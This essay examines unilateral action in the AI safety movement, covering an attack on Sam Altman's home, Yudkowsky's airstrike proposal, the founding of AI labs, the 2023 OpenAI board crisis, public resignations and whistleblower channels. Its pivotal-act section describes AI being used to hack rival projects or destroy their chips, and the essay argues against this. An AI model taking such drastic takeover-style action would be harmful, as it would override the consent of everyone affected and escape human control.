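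Trust is harder to measure. The movement needs company employees to speak to it, officials to meet it and rival countries to trust an agreement. None of them can deal safely with people who would kill whenever their private calculations favoured it. Some of this damage was already visible in April. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she had nothing to do with.

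The charge of insincerity also assumes that people act on everything they believe. Tens of millions of Americans regard abortion as the killing of children, but very few have ever attacked a clinic. Most of them presumably believe just as firmly that murder is wrong.

### The dispute over airstrikes

Yudkowsky's critics can point to his March 2023 article in *TIME*, in which he argued that governments should agree to stop all large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and that he did not want individuals to attack anyone.

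Someone who thinks the government should jail tax evaders is not saying that people may lock up their neighbours for tax evasion. A state can announce a rule in advance, so that everyone knows how to avoid punishment. Its officials have to persuade other people before they act, whereas the man who took a bottle of fuel to Altman's home at 3.37 in the morning had persuaded only himself. Courts or voters can also correct officials afterwards.

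Yudkowsky's proposal still has problems. Bombing a country that never signed the treaty could start a war, and the country could fairly object that it hadn't agreed to the rule. A government that bombed a data centre without its allies' consent would also be acting unilaterally, with far greater means than any activist has. But these are objections to a foreign policy, and people can hold them without thinking the article encouraged anyone to attack Altman.

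Even a reader who agrees that only states should use force may watch states do nothing for three years and decide that he must act himself. Writers who call for drastic state action therefore have some reason to say explicitly, each time, that individuals should not carry it out.

### Does apocalyptic rhetoric cause attacks?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that prominent people keep telling a young, anxious audience that everyone will soon die, and that some of that audience, looking for a purpose, will go to extremes without anyone asking them to. She thinks the alarm at OpenAI's offices over Kirchner in November 2025 should have been warning enough. She does not accuse PauseAI's leaders of calling for violence, and she told Goldman that Elmore has never advocated it.

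This is a serious argument, partly because speakers with a large enough audience can be fairly sure that at least one listener is unstable, even if they can't know which one. AI risk is also associated with a small number of famous people, unlike climate change, so a frightened person can easily find someone to blame. The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama repeat the movement's central claim, and Garry's List reports that he recommended Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on PauseAI's server four months before the attack.

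The website goes further and calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. That is hard to reconcile with the number of people who share the belief. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans see a risk of human extinction from AI, and 61 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 already said that AI could threaten civilisation. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so a majority is more than 130 million people. If as many as ten of them had attacked somebody because of this belief, that would be about one in 13 million.

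People can tell a pollster that there is some risk without worrying much about it, so the fairer comparison is with people who expect extinction soon. That group is far smaller, and nobody has counted it, but it includes many of the movement's full-time researchers and campaigners. They have mostly responded by writing papers, lobbying politicians and protesting outside offices.

Attacks are too rare for the belief to normally lead to violence, but frightening rhetoric could still slightly raise their number, as Weiss-Blatt claims. No poll would detect an increase from no attacks to one, though that one attack would matter a great deal to Altman's family. Nobody has the evidence to settle whether the rhetoric has this effect. The content of psychosis often comes from whatever people around the patient are discussing, so without that rhetoric a man in Moreno-Gama's condition might have fixed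 on something else, or he might not have attacked anyone.

Even if the modest claim is true, people don't have to keep quiet about a danger they have good reason to believe in. Doctors warned of a deadly pandemic in 2020 although some people responded by threatening officials. But the claim does matter for how people give the warning. Evidence can support or undermine the statement that AI may kill everyone, whereas calling a named executive a mass murderer adds no information about the risk and gives an unstable listener a target. Some people in the movement want the public to see those who build advanced AI as reckless or worse, while insisting that nobody should be killed for it. They may be right about the recklessness, but not every listener will remember that they oppose killing.

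Altman asked for something similar after the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He called fear about AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He would benefit from milder criticism of OpenAI, but the request is still reasonable given that his gate had been on fire that morning.

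### Other reasons for attacking technology

People also attack AI and its builders for reasons unrelated to extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired about a dozen shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door and left a note opposing data centres. Residents mostly object to data centres because of electricity prices, water and noise. Crowds burned driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2024 and during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025.

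Anti-technology violence is also much older than the AI safety movement. Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs because he thought industrial society was destroying human freedom. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild injured two academics with a parcel bomb. The group opposed nanotechnology and mentioned the fear that tiny self-copying machines might consume the planet, so its concerns included something like extinction. But its members hated civilisation itself, and better safety tests would hardly have satisfied them.

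Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that such extremists see technology as a single system of interdependent parts and want to destroy it. He warned against confusing them with people who want AI regulated or paused. Many AI safety researchers are technologists themselves and want most of the system to continue. Moreno-Gama doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the writings attributed to him combine the AI safety movement's fears about AI with the extremists' methods.

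Lubrano recommends talking to groups that oppose AI instead of dismissing them. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, objected that machines were ruining their livelihoods, and in his account they turned to violence after nobody listened. Listening is worthwhile in itself, but it would have been difficult in this case. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures, and by February he was seeing a psychiatrist. Kaczynski's bombing campaign ended because his brother recognised the ideas in his published manifesto and went to the FBI. The document police found on Moreno-Gama didn't reach his old college until the day of the attack.

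## Unilateral decisions by AI safety insiders

People who run AI companies or work at them can change the course of the technology far more than protesters can. In November 2023, four OpenAI directors fired Sam Altman in a lawful vote, whereas an attack on his home in April 2026 burned the top of a gate. Some insiders also believe they are helping to prevent a catastrophe, and they too can act without the agreement of others who share that aim.

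### Founding a laboratory

In 2021, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company to build advanced AI, even though they thought it might be catastrophic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic looked for "a middle way". It aimed to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that rivals would have to compete on safety.

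A second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how he once wondered whether to work on AI at all. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train their systems, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He concludes that it matters a great deal who builds AI and how.

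This reasoning relies on two claims about competitors. The first is that they would build AI anyway, and there is decent evidence for it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by months at most.

The other claim, that a careful competitor makes its rivals safer, is harder to judge. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 tying its safeguards to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. But another strong competitor gives every company a reason to hurry. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI or gone into politics instead, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

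Competition has also changed Anthropic's own promises. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment not to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone. In June the company supported a pause on condition that several leading laboratories in several countries stopped too. That position is consistent, but if every company adopts it, none will stop first. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, criticises him for committing, in effect, to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

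The unilateralist's curse fits the founding of AI laboratories fairly well. Any group with enough talent and money can start one, so the groups most confident that they will be careful are the most likely to do so. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, and in 2024 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but the number of companies racing kept growing. Ambition and the hope of wealth would also produce this pattern.

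Founders of a new AI laboratory could consult safety researchers elsewhere, governments and the public, who would all share the risk. They have to persuade investors and employees, but people who think the laboratory is a mistake tend not to invest in it or apply for a job there. The staff's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory should exist. Founders have a legal right to start a company, but doing so may still be unwise.

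### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, some of the people its founders might have consulted criticised the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of trying to amass power in the name of the greater good.

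The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the centre had "joined" a coalition, but six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the centre had led the effort. By then more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates, the leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

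According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the signatories disagreed on almost everything but were all alarmed by a company that equates its own dominance with "the greater good". The criticism is hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge because the group is so broad. That breadth also explains why the statement gives no advice on what Anthropic should do instead, since Verdon and PauseAI could hardly have agreed on any.

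Anthropic would accept some of the facts. It warns about self-improving AI, is building more capable systems, and changed its policy, though the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is debatable because Kaplan defended the change in public. The main dispute is whether a company worried about AI lowers the risk by staying ahead of its rivals. The statement's introduction says that those rivals are racing too, but criticises Anthropic in particular for presenting itself as the safe one. A month earlier, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had written that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment" (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Both criticisms can be true even of a company that has made its competitors somewhat safer.

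### The removal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost that post and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, heard about the decision minutes before the public did.

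By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

Most of the evidence suggests that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him. Many commentators instead called his removal a coup by people afraid of AI, because Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, also attributed the removal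 to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The unilateralist's curse describes this decision poorly, because only the board could dismiss Altman and no director could do it without a majority. But the four votes were less independent than they look. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo, and that most of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. If her account was misleading, it could have misled all of them in the same way. WilmerHale also criticised the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

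The directors acted in secret because they feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out, but the secrecy also kept them from learning that nearly all the staff would side with him. Employees stood to lose a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, while the three outside directors had no shares. During those days hundreds of employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Some of them may well have been fused with the company, but nobody measured this, and the money would have been reason enough to post it.

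Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves when so much profit is at stake. Their own experience supports this, since their board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but lacked the support to make the dismissal last a week.

### Resigning in public

Employees without a vote on the board can still resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

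Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. This was a narrower argument than the headlines suggested. Coxon believed that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

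He did not reveal any wrongdoing, although Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he was worried about what competition would lead it to do. He left two months before his Anthropic shares vested and so lost them, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

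A resignation like this is an act of conscience, and the person who resigns bears most of the consequences. Coxon did not need his colleagues' permission to stop doing work he thought was wrong. Publishing his reasons affected other people, but it left legislators and the public free to decide whether he was right. Releasing a dangerous model's files would be very different because nobody could undo it.

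The curse is still a reason to interpret such warnings with care. Thousands of people work at these companies, and the most alarmed are the most likely to resign in public. Other signs suggested that Coxon was not an outlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Six weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary.

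Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation and speaking up inside it, and warned that when the most critical members leave, fewer people remain to speak up. Weatherman's collectives became more extreme as their doubters left, and an AI company could become less cautious in the same way. But someone who always stays to argue for caution may end up improving the company's reputation and doing a lot of skilled work for it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, so by leaving he also stopped contributing to what he feared.

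### Pivotal acts

The "pivotal act" is the most drastic unilateral step discussed in the movement: one group uses its own powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for it in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that even if a careful group learns to build a very powerful AI that does what its makers intend, other groups will soon be able to build one too, and it takes only one careless group to kill everybody. Without a pivotal act, the careful group's success would therefore gain humanity only months or a few years.

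Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He says he would not do this, and uses the example to show roughly how much power such an act would need. He also argues that no milder act would work. In his view, good advice or persuasive essays from an AI too weak to be dangerous would not stop a determined laboratory, and he does not expect governments to stop one in time.

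If he is right about the alternatives, the argument is hard to reject, but its conclusion depends heavily on how pessimistic a person is. If a failed attempt would kill everyone, an attempt looks worthwhile whenever its chance of success is higher than humanity's chance of surviving without it. An attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success should therefore appeal to someone who puts that chance of survival at 1 per cent and horrify someone who puts it at 80 per cent.

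If ten groups could each use their AI against rivals, the one that went ahead would probably be the most pessimistic about everyone else or the most confident in its own AI, so the unilateralist's curse applies in full. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk, but almost nobody could be consulted, because a warning would give rivals time to defend themselves. A mistake might also be permanent. No law or office gives a company the authority to act this way, and an individual's conscience is a poor substitute when the decision affects eight billion other people.

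Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry one out. The plans he discussed would use AI to shut down rival projects by force, for instance by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. A company known to have such a plan gives its rivals a reason to race, because the loser expects an attack. Governments and outside inspectors have less reason to trust it. People who object to the plan will leave or never join, so the company has fewer of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

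Critch agrees that the world may need to make it impossible for anyone to build a catastrophic AI. He thinks many people and institutions could achieve this in stages, for example by demonstrating the danger publicly and then agreeing on safety rules for AI hardware. Yudkowsky could reply that this process is too slow, which is their main disagreement. Neither can prove his case, but a failed pivotal act could do more harm than a failed cooperative effort. It could start a war or cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, whereas people may still have time to try something else if cooperation fails.

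Yudkowsky has since focused his public advocacy on an international treaty, which would at least require governments to agree. But the suspicion Critch described has not gone away. The MisAnthropic Statement expresses much the same fear when it accuses Anthropic of seeking power for the greater good, although the company has announced no plan to disable its rivals.

### Boards, evaluators and whistleblowers

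OpenAI's directors had depended on Altman and a few executives for information about the company. Outside evaluators could give a board and the public another source. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic committed to this access in September 2026. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, which is some evidence for Amodei's claim that companies can push each other towards safety.

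The right to publish findings does not give evaluators the power to stop anything, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to publish regular reports on their risks and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, however, the evaluators will have a reason not to upset them. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, found that most of what the scheme depended on, including the institutions that would assess companies, did not yet exist.

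Anthropic also has a trust that elects a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Its purpose is to keep directors from answering only to shareholders. But OpenAI's outside directors had no shares either, and their independence did not help them once the staff and the main investor turned against them. A board needs to make allies before a crisis, which is difficult if it rarely talks to anyone but the chief executive.

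Whistleblower channels give employees an alternative to staying silent or going public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They wanted protection for going public only where these channels had failed. Using the channels first makes sense given the unilateralist's curse, because someone else can check the employee's judgement before confidential information becomes public.

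California adopted part of the idea in a 2025 law, which requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law also forbids them to punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but only protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It might not have covered Coxon, who trained models, and the race he complained about broke no rule he could report.

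### Talking to competitors

Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from discussing a slowdown with one another, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using the two men's public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement (Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They argue that a slowdown would harm people who pay for AI services (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

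The case may fail, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say less to its rivals in the meantime. The law also serves a good purpose, since companies that meet to agree on slowing down for safety could use the same meetings to keep prices high. A waiver that covered only safety and let officials read the minutes would reduce that danger.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wants the AI safety movement to become more cooperative. In a 2024 essay he called it "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its usual strategies, such as raising money, placing people in government and gaining influence at AI companies, tend to increase its power. He did not accuse its members of being selfish, but outsiders cannot see their motives and have good reason to resist a group that keeps gaining power and says it is for everyone's benefit.

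Ngo recommends paying more attention to legitimacy, for instance by being open about one's aims and informing the public rather than trying to get allies into key positions. He would also put more weight on helping whoever ends up in charge respond competently. Critics of the essay rightly objected that the movement is not one group and that some of its organisations actively oppose each other, but this matters less to an outsider who sees them asking for similar laws. Ngo's advice would have helped OpenAI's board, which gave the public one vague sentence about why it had dismissed Altman. It is less useful to someone who has already tried to inform the public and been ignored.

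### Who may call a protest?

Members of the movement have also argued about how much say they should have over one another's protests. In February 2024 Holly Elmore's PauseAI US held a lawful demonstration outside OpenAI. The company had changed its usage policy on military work, but Elmore's press release mistakenly said it had changed its charter, which sets out its basic principles. She corrected the materials, told the protesters in their group chat and went ahead. By her account, Mikhail Samin, a campaigner who attended, thought this was not enough. He sent her a draft suggesting that the effective altruism community needed mechanisms to prevent unilateral action of this kind by a prominent member.

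Samin had a point about accuracy, because a false claim in a press release can damage other groups that criticise OpenAI, and those groups had no chance to check this one. But the error was easy to correct, and nobody had to attend. A second person comparing the press release with OpenAI's documents would have caught it, and Elmore planned to have her first employee do such checks in future.

A community veto would have been a much bigger step. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need that community's approval. Many effective altruists also worked for AI companies or had friends who did, so giving them a say over protests against those companies would be like letting a factory's managers vote on whether its workers may strike. Voluntary consultation avoids this problem because an organiser can ask for objections and still decide for herself.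 In November 2026 Elmore and Samin both signed the MisAnthropic Statement.
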